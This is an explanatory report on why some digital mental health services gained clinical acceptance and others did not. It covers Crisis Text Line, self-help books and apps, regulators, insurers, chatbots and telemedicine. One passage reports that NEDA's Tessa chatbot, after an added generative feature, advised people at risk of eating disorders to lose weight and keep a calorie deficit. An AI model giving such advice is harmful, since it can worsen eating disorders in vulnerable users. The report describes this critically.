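The dispute did not visibly reduce use of the service. Its total rose from 1.7 million conversations in January 2018 to nearly 7 million in spring 2022, an average of about 1.2 million a year. Crisis Text Line's *United in Empathy* (2023) reports 1.3 million conversations in 2022, the year of the dispute. By January 2025 the total in the United States was nearly 10 million, and the service had trained more than 71,000 volunteers. These totals are too rounded to rule out a modest decline in some years, and growing demand for crisis help could have hidden a loss of trust. Many texters had probably never heard of Loris.ai, and people in a crisis may not compare privacy policies.

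Institutions kept working with the service too. It joined the Lifeline network in February 2022, within weeks of Politico's report, though the two organisations may have settled the terms earlier. Slides published by Crisis Now (2023), a site about crisis services, list it as a member of the 988 network with accreditation from the American Association of Suicidology. Universities still collaborate with it on research. These partners had reason to judge the counselling separately from the data handling, since nobody had shown that the licence made the volunteers' help worse.

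The dispute most clearly damaged Crisis Text Line's claim that it could be trusted to govern its own data. EPIC withdrew its support for that claim, a former volunteer campaigned for reform, and the journal corrected an article that the service had used as evidence of good practice. In response, Crisis Text Line cut all ties with Loris.ai, wrote a separate policy for volunteers, published a list of texters' digital rights, and since 2023 has had an ethics board oversee its in-house research. However, a research ethics board would not necessarily review a commercial licence, and the service can still rewrite its own policies.

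## Why did self-help apps gain millions of users but little clinical acceptance?

People who use self-help apps usually have to follow the instructions alone, as with a self-help book, while someone who texts a crisis line reaches a volunteer whose supervisor can watch the conversation. Psychologists had been arguing about self-help books for about 30 years before Apple opened its App Store.

### Gerald Rosen and the untested self-help book

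In 1969 George Miller, president of the American Psychological Association, urged psychologists to teach people how to help themselves. Gerald Rosen, a psychologist in Seattle, wrote two self-help books, one on overcoming fears and one on relaxation. He came to regret both, according to *Self-help or self-hoax?* (Bates, 1990). The publisher had made exaggerated claims for the first, and Rosen accepted responsibility for them. The second was "basically untested". In 1978 Rosen chaired an association task force on self-help materials.

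Rosen's main argument was that a method can work well with a therapist and fail as a book. Rosen and Lilienfeld (2015), in *On the Failure of Psychology to Advance Self-Help*, give several examples from the 1970s:

- A treatment for premature ejaculation worked when couples had a little contact with a therapist. Of six couples who tried it alone, none completed it.
- Four of five mothers toilet-trained their children with a therapist's help, but only one of five succeeded with the book *Toilet Training in Less Than a Day* alone. Failed attempts went along with more problem behaviour and more bad feeling between mother and child.
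- Rosen and a colleague added a system of self-rewards to a program for overcoming fears, expecting it to keep people going. The share who complied fell from 50% to zero.

These studies were tiny. Rosen and Lilienfeld's calculation that 100,000 copies of the toilet-training book might leave 80,000 children untrained is based on five mothers, and they present it as conjecture. But the examples are enough to show that testing a method is not the same as testing each product that uses it. The last example also shows that a sensible change can ruin a program, so a revised program needs a new test.

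Supporters of self-help books had evidence too. In one study that Bates describes, two-thirds of people who read one of two books on depression improved significantly, about the same proportion as with a therapist. Rosen did not dispute that books could help but objected to selling them untested. Rosen and Lilienfeld cite an estimate that more than 3,000 self-help books are published each year and about 95% have never been tested.

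Some psychologists defended publishing self-help books without testing them. Two of them had written a book on managing diabetes but had tested its method only in a three-hour workshop led by professionals. They replied to critics that hardly anyone tests a self-help book before publishing it, and pointed to 18 studies of other materials that used the same kind of therapy. Rosen and Lilienfeld examined those studies and one newer paper, and found that in 14 of the 19, participants had help from a coach, a therapist or encouraging phone calls, so those 14 could not show what a reader would achieve alone.

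Testing also showed that people might not finish a self-help book or follow its advice, a problem apps later shared. Robert Kohlenberg, a psychologist at the University of Washington, spent two years testing versions of a book on migraine with hundreds of people. They were willing and motivated, but only 20% read the whole book, and 2–4% followed all its advice. Rosen wanted the association to endorse books that met a standard, much as dentists endorse toothpaste. A colleague, Richard Stuart, feared that policing books would infringe free speech and invite lawsuits.

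### What trials of apps found

Apps soon became even harder to keep track of than books. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps* cites estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 mental health apps exist. Researchers have tested only a small fraction of them, though the number of trials has grown quickly. *Standalone smartphone apps for mental health*, a 2019 meta-analysis, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify recommending apps as standalone treatments.

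After more than 100 new trials, *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 randomised trials. The average effect size was 0.28 for depression, among 33,567 participants, and 0.26 for generalised anxiety, among 22,394, which is close to the effects of unguided ICBT. For depression, 11.5 people would need to use an app for one more of them to benefit than in a control group. For anxiety, the number was 12.4.

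Apps that used cognitive behavioural techniques or a chatbot had larger effects on depression than apps that didn't. This comparison was across different trials, so other differences between them might explain the result. For panic, app users in two trials did slightly worse than controls, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Only 6% of the trials met all five criteria for a low risk of bias, according to The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*, a commentary on the meta-analysis. Effects were larger against inactive control groups than against usual care or a placebo, so some of the benefit may come from having any app at all. But the averages held up when Linardon and colleagues removed the small trials and those with a higher risk of bias, so poor methods are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

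Only 14% of the apps in these trials came with human guidance, so the results apply mainly to people using an app alone. But most apps have never been tested in a trial, so a doctor can't infer much from the average effect of 0.28 about the particular app a patient has downloaded.

### How quickly users stop

Trials also provide little evidence of how long people use an app without a researcher involved. Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019), in *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, measured this with data from a company that tracks phone app use. They searched Google's app store for apps on anxiety, depression and emotional well-being. The relevant apps with at least 5,000 installs had more than 92 million installs in total, and eight of them accounted for over half.

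Baumel and colleagues then studied 93 free, unguided apps with at least 10,000 installs each. On an average day, 4% of the people who had the median app on their phones opened it. The table shows the share of new users who opened an app on the 30th day after first using it.

| Main technique | Median share opening the app on day 30 |
|---|---|
| All 93 apps | 3.3% |
| Peer support (2 apps) | 8.9% |
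| Tracking moods or symptoms | 6.1% |
| Mindfulness or meditation | 4.7% |
| Breathing exercises | 0.0% |

Most users left early, and median retention was down to 3.9% by day 15. Some apps kept many more users. The developers of PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, reported that 41.6% of users were still using it after a month. But fewer than 1% of people who used MoodGYM on the open internet completed all its modules, compared with 16% of those who started it in England's REEACT trial.

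According to Baumel and colleagues, people persist longer in trials partly because they talk to research staff and fill in regular assessments, for which they may be paid. Trials also tend to attract people who are more willing than most to stick with an online program. Even so, *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) cites trials in which up to 60% of participants did not complete all the modules.

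### Small effects and few lasting users

As a rough estimate, if 1,000 people with symptoms of depression used an app as trial participants do, about 87 more would benefit than without it (1,000 ÷ 11.5). If that rate applied only to the 33 who opened it on day 30, about three more would benefit (33 ÷ 11.5).

The lower figure is probably too pessimistic. Trial averages usually include people who stopped early, so the benefit does not depend on everyone finishing. Someone who uses an app once a week could easily not open it on day 30, and someone else might learn one useful exercise and leave. Linardon and colleagues' 2025 review also found only a weak correlation between use and improvement (0.16 across 13 trials), so differences in use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in improvement. Even that correlation may partly exist because people who already felt better kept using the apps.

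The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because many trials compared an app with doing nothing and because ordinary users get no calls from researchers. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, so an app with a million users might help between 3,000 and 87,000 people, which might well justify a cheap product. But a family doctor treating one depressed patient has to consider that the patient will probably stop using the app within two weeks, and that the doctor may not find out.

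### Wellness products and medical devices

American law treats apps differently depending on what their makers claim. *Pear Therapeutics' Failure* (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), a teaching case from Stanford's business school, distinguishes wellness apps from digital therapeutics. A wellness app offers help with matters such as sleep, mood or stress, but its maker does not claim that it treats an illness. A digital therapeutic is software whose maker claims that it treats a specific condition. The maker needs clinical evidence and has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

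Wellness apps and regulated treatments can look alike to someone who is unwell. Of the 93 popular apps that Baumel and colleagues studied, 59 focused on mental health problems, and nearly all 93 included some elements of cognitive behavioural therapy. A company can therefore offer therapeutic techniques to anxious people without showing a regulator that its product relieves anxiety. Because no clinician chose the app or is monitoring the user, the user may have no professional to hold responsible if it does harm.

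The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, fills part of this gap. In January 2016 it settled a case against Lumos Labs, the maker of Lumosity, which offered 40 "brain training" games and charged $299.95 for lifetime membership. According to the FTC, the company had claimed that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, could delay dementia and reduce the effects of stroke, post-traumatic stress and chemotherapy. It had also solicited some customer testimonials through contests with prizes such as an iPad.

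Lumos Labs paid $2 million of a $50 million judgment. The order suspended the rest because of the company's finances and required the company to have reliable scientific evidence before making such claims again.

BetterHelp's problem was privacy. It connects customers with human counsellors online, so it is closer to telemedicine than to a self-help app, and it belongs to Teladoc, the company that fought the Texas Medical Board. BetterHelp asked new customers about matters such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and promised to keep the answers private. In March 2023 the FTC alleged that it had passed email addresses and health information to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. The FTC said BetterHelp told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show advertisements to similar people, and that this brought in tens of thousands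 of paying customers.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds, and the final FTC order banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The company did not admit wrongdoing, Healthcare Dive reported. It called its conduct "industry-standard practice", according to Fortune (2023). That doesn't excuse the conduct, and it suggests a worrying problem across the industry. The FTC later made a similar accusation against Cerebral.

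These cases held companies accountable for broken promises, but only after years of sales. BetterHelp's refunds, for example, went to people who had signed up between August 2017 and December 2020. The FTC also does not test whether apps work before they go on sale, so if a company makes only vague claims and keeps users' data private, it can sell an ineffective app and the FTC will have little to object to.

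### Pear Therapeutics and the insurers

Some companies tried to gain medical standing by accepting the FDA's requirements. Pear Therapeutics, founded in 2013, wanted doctors to prescribe software, and insurers to pay for it, as they do with drugs. In 2017 its reSET program for substance use disorder became the first prescription digital therapeutic with FDA authorisation. A later program, reSET-O, was a 12-week course with small rewards for people taking buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction.

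FDA authorisation did not oblige anyone to pay for an app. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER, 2020), which assesses whether treatments are worth their price, asked an independent panel to review reSET-O and two similar products. The panel found the evidence inadequate to show a net health benefit from any of them, and judged reSET-O poor long-term value at its price. The main reason, according to pharmaphorum's *Digital therapies for opioid use disorder need more data, says ICER*, was that no randomised trial had shown that the products improved long-term abstinence or kept people in treatment longer. The experts wanted randomised trials of these outcomes or, at a minimum, good observational studies with a suitable comparison group.

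Insurers raised similar objections. Triple-S, an insurer in Puerto Rico, classed digital therapies for substance use disorders as "investigational" because the evidence was insufficient to show better health overall. Tai and colleagues explain that payers also wanted to know how the programs compared with other mental health care and whether they would save money. Even the method of payment was uncertain:

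- As a drug, a program could command a high price, but the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers were slow to support it.
- As a device, it could use a general billing code, which left little room to charge more for a better product and did not guarantee payment.
- As part of a clinician's service, it fitted existing payment rules, but it earned less and needed the clinician's time.
- Patients could pay for it themselves, but few wanted to spend hundreds of dollars on something that looked like a cheap or free app.

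Pear filed for bankruptcy on April 7, 2023. MMIT's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics* reports that the company had laid off about 92% of its staff. An expert quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive said nearly half of its revenue had come from three payers.

Corey McCann, Pear's founder and chief executive, blamed the insurers. In a statement quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core*, he wrote that Pear had shown that clinicians would prescribe its products, that patients improved and that payers saved money, but that payers could still refuse to cover them. He also mentioned difficult market conditions. ICER's findings make his account of the evidence hard to accept in full, at least for reSET-O. But insurers' caution also put companies in a difficult position, because payers wanted long, expensive trials, and a company without paying customers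 had to raise the money from investors.

### Payment in Germany and under Medicare

Germany tried to solve this problem by law. Since 2020, its doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe apps from an official list. The apps are known as DiGA, from the German for "digital health applications", and the statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten Germans, must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides which apps to list. An app can join permanently if its maker already has good evidence of benefit; otherwise it can join provisionally, normally for a year, and earn money while the maker runs a trial.

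Insurers objected to paying for apps that had not yet been shown to work, and a few apps later left the list because their makers could not show a benefit. Insurers also objected to the prices. A maker could set its own price for the first year, often several hundred euros for a 90-day course, before negotiating with the insurers' national association. Negotiated prices were often much lower. However, the early income could pay for trials that small companies might not otherwise be able to afford. Starting in 2026, a 2024 law requires part of an app's price to depend on its results.

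Medicare did not cover prescription digital therapeutics when Pear filed for bankruptcy, as Citeline's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics* noted. In January 2025, Medicare introduced three billing codes for digital mental health treatment. One pays a clinician for supplying an FDA-cleared device and teaching the patient to use it. The other two pay for the time the clinician spends each month reviewing the patient's use of the device and discussing it. The device must support treatment the clinician is already managing.

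Under the German scheme, insurers buy the app as a product, whereas Medicare pays a clinician who makes the app part of ordinary care. Medicare's approach is closer to guided ICBT, and it deals with the lack of professional follow-up that makes doctors wary of apps. But companies can be less certain of their income, because Medicare set no national price for the devices and left pricing to the regional contractors that process its claims. Neither scheme pays for ordinary wellness apps or requires doctors to prescribe anything.

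### CT-155 for schizophrenia

The newest attempt has better evidence than most. In October 2026 the FDA cleared CT-155, an app that Click Therapeutics makes and sells as Motivista, to treat the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation, loss of pleasure and social withdrawal. Antipsychotic drugs do little for these symptoms, and the FDA had never authorised a treatment specifically for them. Patients use the app for 16 weeks alongside care from a clinician.

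The CONVOKE trial randomised 457 adults to CT-155 or to a control app with educational lessons about schizophrenia. Its published protocol, *Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*, describes a double-blind design, in which neither participants nor assessors were supposed to know who had which app. Symptom scores improved by 6.8 points with CT-155 and 4.2 points with the control app (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). The difference of 2.6 points corresponds to an effect size of 0.36.

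That is larger than the average for depression apps, even though CT-155 was tested against a control app, which is harder to beat than a waiting list. The control group improved by 4.2 points, so a trial without a control app could have overstated the benefit by that much. App use probably does not explain the difference between the groups, since 76.5% of the control group kept up strong use through week 15, compared with 70.4% of the CT-155 group. Both rates are far above what Baumel and colleagues found for ordinary apps.

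Psychiatric News' *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (2026) reports that the app's gains came in relationships and leisure, while work and study improved only modestly and by similar amounts in both trial groups. All participants were on stable medication and had a smartphone and regular internet access, so the trial did not test the app on people who were newly diagnosed, starting a new drug or without stable housing.

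Payment was still uncertain when CT-155 was cleared. Click's chief commercial officer said only that insurers and state Medicaid programs should want to cover the app. Boehringer Ingelheim, the drug company that developed it with Click, had returned its commercial rights earlier that year but promised to help fund the launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Click claims FDA okay for first-in-class schizophrenia DTx* (2026). CT-155 has been tested in a randomised trial against a convincing control, which answers one of the objections payers made to Pear. Click has not yet shown that the app saves money or that its effects last, though it is running a further study of how long they do.

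### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health had one of the best-known mental health chatbots but never completed the FDA review that Pear and Click did. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), the chatbot appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and the company raised $8 million the following year. In 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which can speed up a review but does not authorise a product.

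The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's other products, which were for adults, adolescents and new mothers. In the same document, the company describes a bond between users and the chatbot comparable to the one between patients and human therapists. A reader could easily come away with more confidence in the products than their legal status justified.

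In April 2025 Woebot Health told users that its app would close on June 30. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*) and said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). A company that waited for authorisation risked releasing outdated software, while general-purpose chatbots that made no medical claims could improve every few months.

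This is the founder's own explanation, and regulation may not have been the only cause. The cost of FDA authorisation is easier to justify if insurers are likely to pay afterwards, and Pear had gone bankrupt two years earlier despite having several authorised products. Woebot had been popular for eight years but had no dependable medical income. No one reported that it closed because the chatbot had harmed its users.

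### How Tessa changed after its trial

Tessa, a prevention program that led people through exercises on body image, gave harmful advice even though researchers had designed it carefully and tested it. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Tessa could send only replies that experts had written in advance, because the team thought AI was not ready to write its own replies to people at risk of eating disorders. In a trial with about 700 volunteers, published in 2021, it appeared to reduce concerns about weight and shape, at least in the short term.

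The company Cass ran NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, free of charge. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) describes what followed. In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers to users' questions. That October, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. The wording soon disappeared. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that another problem, this one involving the generative feature, arose in early 2023 and that Cass had dealt with it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, did not know which incident he meant.

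Meanwhile NEDA had decided to close its helpline, which had operated for more than 20 years. On March 31, 2023, Thompson told the helpline's volunteers that the charity would turn to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. Thompson later said that the closure and the move to this technology were separate decisions, and that NEDA had never meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection.

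In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had developed an eating disorder in childhood, tried Tessa after hearing about the change. It recommended losing one or two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice could encourage an eating disorder, though many doctors would consider it ordinary for someone who needed to lose weight. Maxwell posted about the conversation and sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on May 30.

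NEDA and Cass both apologised but disagreed about who was responsible. Thompson said Cass had never told the charity about the new feature and NEDA would not have approved it. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. He also said the earlier advice about snacks came from Tessa's prewritten script, not from generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both were right, someone had also altered the script, and even the scripted part of Tessa was no longer the version tested in the trial.

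The trial may have been sound and still given NEDA little evidence about the chatbot Maxwell used. The researchers had tested fixed replies in a prevention program. By May 2023, Tessa could compose its own answers, and people looking for a helpline, some of them already seriously ill, were more likely to come across it. Either change would have been a reason to test Tessa again.

Rosen had made the same point about books in the 1970s, but a printed book stays the same after testing. Tai and colleagues list frequent updates among the advantages of digital therapeutics over drugs, since a company can fix faults and respond to data from users. Updates also let a company replace a tested product with an untested one under the same name. In Tessa's case, the researchers who understood the risks no longer controlled the software, and the charity whose name was on it said it did not know about the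 change.

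## What separated acceptance from rejection in these four histories?

Trial results alone did not determine acceptance or rejection in any of these histories. The National Eating Disorders Association withdrew the chatbot Tessa although an earlier version had done well in a trial, and in 2020 Medicare began to pay for many kinds of video visit that researchers had barely tested. The table compares other factors that may have mattered. It separates guided from unguided ICBT because health services treated them differently.

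| Form of care | Evidence | Accountable party | Professional role | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided ICBT | Many randomised trials; on average about as good as face-to-face CBT | The clinic and its therapists | Therapists assess patients, give feedback and respond to risk | Public health budgets in some countries | Standard treatment in a few countries |
| Unguided ICBT | Randomised trials; small average benefit | Whoever runs the program | Little or none | Public funds or research grants for some programs | Some public services offer it |
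| Telemedicine | Good for some uses, such as stroke and psychiatry; thin for others | Licensed clinicians | Clinicians give the care | Narrow before March 2020, broad but temporary since | Routine in the United States |
| Crisis text lines | Surveys of texters without a control group | The nonprofit that runs the line | Paid professionals supervise volunteers | Government grants and donations | Public standing, with a dispute over data |
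| Consumer apps | Small average benefit in trials; most apps untested | The company | Usually none | Mostly users; few insurers | Millions of users, little clinical acceptance |

Guided ICBT and telemedicine are the most firmly established in ordinary medicine, and in both a clinician is responsible for the patient. Consumer apps usually have no clinician and no regular payer, and their makers face looser privacy rules. HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, covers health plans and providers that bill for care but not most consumer apps, as *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026) explains on the website of one such app.

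The table cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because it has only five rows and the forms of care with a clinician also tend to have better evidence and steadier payment. Comparisons within a single history are more informative because fewer things differ.

### Telemedicine before and after March 2020

Telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits rose from less than 1% in February 2020 to 43.5% in April, according to ASPE, a research office in the federal health department. New evidence cannot explain a rise that fast, because doctors knew little more about the quality of video visits in April than in February. Older trials may still have helped by making officials more comfortable lifting restrictions on telehealth.

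The danger of infection and the new payment rules arrived within weeks of each other, so their effects in the spring of 2020 cannot be separated. By 2023 the emergency was ending but the payment rules remained, and telehealth was still far more common than before the pandemic. Emergency need therefore explains much of the peak but not most of the lasting increase. The payment rules are one likely reason for that increase, and another is that clinicians had bought equipment and learned to use it.

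The lapse in Medicare coverage in October 2025 is better evidence about the effect of payment, because no health emergency began or ended that month. Telemedicine use fell almost twice as far in traditional Medicare as in private plans that could keep paying. The American Telemedicine Association estimated that about 30% of hospitals and health systems had stopped offering telehealth to Medicare patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown*. The association represents the industry and wanted payment restored, so its estimate is only a rough guide.

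Paying for telemedicine did not guarantee its use, however. *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22* (Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared American health systems in 2020, when all were under the same Medicare rules. Telemedicine made up 26.8% of visits in the quarter of systems that used it most and 9.5% in the quarter that used it least. Local infection rates may explain part of that gap, but managers and clinicians probably also made different choices.

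Telemedicine was also rare in Norway before the pandemic. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites a national audit from 2013, when 75% of Norwegian hospitals had adopted telehealth in principle. In the specialties that took part, fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations used it, despite long distances and strong political support. Factors other than American payment rules could therefore keep telemedicine rare.

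### Guided and unguided internet therapy

Guided and unguided courses can contain the same lessons, so the main difference between them is the therapist. Guidance usually improved results only modestly, but guided and unguided courses differ much more in acceptance. All five established clinics that Titov and colleagues compared gave patients regular contact with a therapist.

The therapist's effect on symptoms may be only part of the reason. Therapists also assess suicide risk, refer patients who need other care, and answer for the treatment if something goes wrong. A health service could reasonably want a therapist for this work even if guidance did not improve average results. Because the same person provides the guidance and does this other work, comparing guided and unguided courses cannot show whether health services valued better outcomes or a responsible clinician more.

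England is a partial exception. Its guideline body endorsed computer programs that came with little support, so an institution can accept a treatment in which people play only a small role. After the disappointing REEACT trial, English researchers tested versions with more support.

Greenhalgh and colleagues found a similar contrast outside mental health, between two British products that help families organise care for a relative. A small software company built a web portal that was free for families, and at first did not expect anyone to need training or continuing support. Fewer than five families ever actively used it. A caregivers' charity designed an app with caregivers, invited families to use it and supported them. The app cost £2.99, but more than 1,000 families were using it by the time the study appeared. The products also differed in design and in who promoted them, so support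 was not necessarily the reason for the difference in use.

### Crisis Text Line before and after January 2022

Crisis Text Line's published totals show no sudden fall in use after the dispute over its data. Its volunteers did the same work before and after the dispute, so such a fall might have indicated lost trust. The service counted about 1.3 million conversations in 2021 and slightly more in 2022. Its *Annual Trends* reports that people contacted it over 1.5 million times in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

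Governments also continued to fund Crisis Text Line. Its *Financial Statements* (2025) record $15.5 million in government grants in 2023 and $22.1 million in 2024, about half of its operating income in each year. The service still sold data products after the dispute, earning $3.6 million in 2024 from contracts that give customers access to a data dashboard, though such access need not involve handing over conversations.

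Growing need could still have hidden a loss of trust. *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*, a 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that contacts to the national hotlines rose in 2025. Trujillo also cites survey answers suggesting that two-thirds of texters have no access to professional mental health support, so their continued use is weak evidence of trust.

Volunteers were more likely than texters to have heard about the dispute, and they could easily leave. More than 20,000 people volunteered in 2021. According to the financial statements, more than 16,000 volunteered in 2023 and more than 15,000 in 2024, and the monthly average fell from over 6,100 to over 4,300 between those two years. Some volunteers may have left because of Loris.ai, but the pandemic had probably drawn in people who later had less free time, and the monthly average fell about two years after the news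 broke.

The comparison is also unusual because Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing within three days of Politico's report. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member Danah Boyd wrote that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported that a British helpline using the same software was assured that none of its data had gone to Loris.ai. The episode therefore shows that a crisis line can keep its funders and users after a scandal that it ends quickly, but not what would have happened if the board had gone on defending the arrangement.

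### Public demand and Rogers's theory of diffusion

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American sociologist Everett Rogers, popularised the study of how new ideas spread. He argued that people adopt an innovation sooner if they see a clear advantage in it, it suits their values and habits, and they find it easy to understand. It also helps if they can try it on a small scale and see how it has worked for others. A few people adopt it early, others learn from them, and once enough people have adopted it, it can keep spreading on its own.

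Swedish ICBT fits this account well. Therapists could try a course with a few patients while continuing their ordinary work, and a national register later let clinics see one another's results. Internet treatment took about 16 years to go from one hospital's tinnitus course to a shared national platform.

Rogers's theory of how innovations spread fits American telemedicine badly. The theory centres on personal influence, although Rogers recognised that authorities sometimes impose an innovation and that people sometimes abandon one. In March 2020, doctors turned to video because governments changed the rules and patients were afraid to visit clinics, not because colleagues had gradually persuaded them. Most of the new use disappeared when patients could safely return.

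Consumer apps show how little public demand can achieve without institutional support. They are cheap and easy to try, as Rogers would recommend, and millions of people have installed them. But insurers and guideline writers, not users, decide whether an app becomes part of medicine. Doctors also rarely see what happens after a patient downloads one, so a good result may not persuade them to recommend it to the next patient.

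### Complexity and the NASSS framework

Greenhalgh and colleagues wanted to explain why health services so often abandon new technology after a promising start. They reviewed earlier theories and followed six British programs for up to three years, conducting 165 interviews. Their framework is called NASSS, for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. It has questions about seven areas:

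- the illness
- the technology
- its value to the developer and to patients
- the staff, patients and families who have to use it
- the organisation that adopts it
- the wider setting, including law, payment and professional rules
- how all of these adapt to one another over time

Users of the framework rate each area as simple, complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (unpredictable and hard to break into parts). In the six programs, complicated problems made success harder but not impossible. Programs that were complex in several areas "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed".

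Telemedicine before the pandemic is a good fit. One of the six programs offered video appointments in four British clinical services. Patients and staff liked them when the equipment worked, and the appointments seemed safe. But a clinic for pregnant women with diabetes gave them up because its patients usually saw several clinicians and carried their own paper notes. Heart failure nurses paused them because they needed to check patients' heart rhythms and swollen legs. The other two services, for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery, eventually held about 20% of follow-up appointments by video. Managers also struggled to get a nationally approved price for remote appointments. A trial comparing only patients' health after video and in-person visits would have missed most of these obstacles.

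Crisis text lines fit this pattern poorly. Suicidal crises are dangerous and unpredictable, which would count as complex, and the service began without proof of benefit or a settled source of income. It still spread across the country, perhaps partly because texting is simple and the founders built a new organisation around it, so no hospital had to change its routines.

A defender of NASSS could use those facts to rate text lines as less complex. This flexibility makes the framework weaker at explaining the past, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find ratings to match it. Greenhalgh and colleagues offered their questions as a guide to discussion, not a checklist, and called for further testing.

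### Professional self-interest and Abbott's theory of professions

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for control over particular kinds of work. Each claims that its specialised knowledge qualifies it to diagnose and treat certain problems, and defends that claim in law, in public and in the workplace. A profession may try to exclude a rival, or let others do part of the work under its supervision.

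The Texas Medical Board's fight with Teladoc fits the theory, since practising doctors wrote a rule that would have kept out a cheaper competitor. But the fight was partly within the profession, because Teladoc's doctors also held Texas licences. Abbott's idea of supervised work also helps explain why professionals organised less resistance to guided ICBT and crisis lines. Psychologists and psychiatrists developed many of these services themselves, and either kept responsibility for patients or supervised the volunteers.

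Pear Therapeutics fits this pattern poorly. Its products needed a clinician's prescription, so doctors stayed in control, and its founder believed clinicians would prescribe them. The obstacle was insurers, who had no clinical role to protect and doubted both the evidence and the price.

Self-interest is also hard to distinguish from concern for patients. When six British hospitals tested home monitoring for heart failure, some reluctant clinicians feared for their jobs, while others thought patients "deserved better". A clinician could have both concerns, and could be right about the patients. Rosen's campaign against untested self-help books is harder to attribute to self-interest, since he criticised products he and his colleagues were selling.

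### What starts acceptance and what sustains it

Enthusiasts and emergencies have often started new forms of care. Kenneth Bird was a doctor frustrated by traffic who had a federal grant, university researchers started Swedish ICBT, and the pandemic brought telemedicine to almost every clinic in America. But none of these could fund a service year after year.

Greenhalgh and colleagues describe earlier work by Van Dyk, an industrial engineer, who found that the main problem changes as a service grows. Developers of a prototype have to show that it works. People running a small pilot have to win over staff, often with trial evidence. Wider use in one area requires a regular budget to replace the research grant, and national use depends more on regulation, common standards and security.

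The television clinics of the 1970s closed when they needed a regular budget, while Saskatchewan's ICBT service got one and survived. Telemedicine went through the stages out of order. Congress was still debating whether to pay for it permanently years after doctors had widely adopted it.

The best-supported finding is that regular payment sustains acceptance, because telemedicine use fell when payment lapsed and several services closed without it. The evidence that acceptance depends on having a responsible clinician is weaker. Guided ICBT and telemedicine both had one, but no comparison shows whether acceptance came from the clinician's responsibility or from the clinician's effect on patients. Trial evidence seems to matter most when a payer is free to refuse. Insurers cited weak evidence as a reason not to pay for Pear's products, whereas Medicare expanded telemedicine coverage in March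 2020 without waiting for new trials.

Established services can still shrink. *In a challenging financial landscape, health systems adjust virtual care programs* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Dartmouth Health and Mass General Brigham, which includes the hospital where Bird worked, are cutting back telehealth and hospital care at home. Experts attributed the cuts to tight budgets and unrealistic expectations, and did not think hospitals had lost faith in virtual care.

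Crisis lines have a similar weakness because they depend on very few funders. One funder supplied 99% of Crisis Text Line's government grants in 2024. The wider 988 network relies on federal money that passes through a single administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, which received $255 million for the work in May 2026 (SAMHSA, 2026). Having one administrator and certified local centres makes it clear who is accountable for the service, but it also lets one political decision affect the whole network.

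### Acceptance, merit and the limits of the comparison

A form of care can gain acceptance before anyone knows how well it works. England's endorsement of Beating the Blues is the clearest example. Crisis Text Line's reputation has also grown faster than the evidence for it. Its *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) calls the service highly effective, based on data from more than 450,000 texters, and builds on the methods of a much smaller 2022 study by outside researchers. The larger sample makes the averages more precise, but there is still no control group. Conversely, a cheap unguided course with a small benefit could help many people even if few doctors recommend it.

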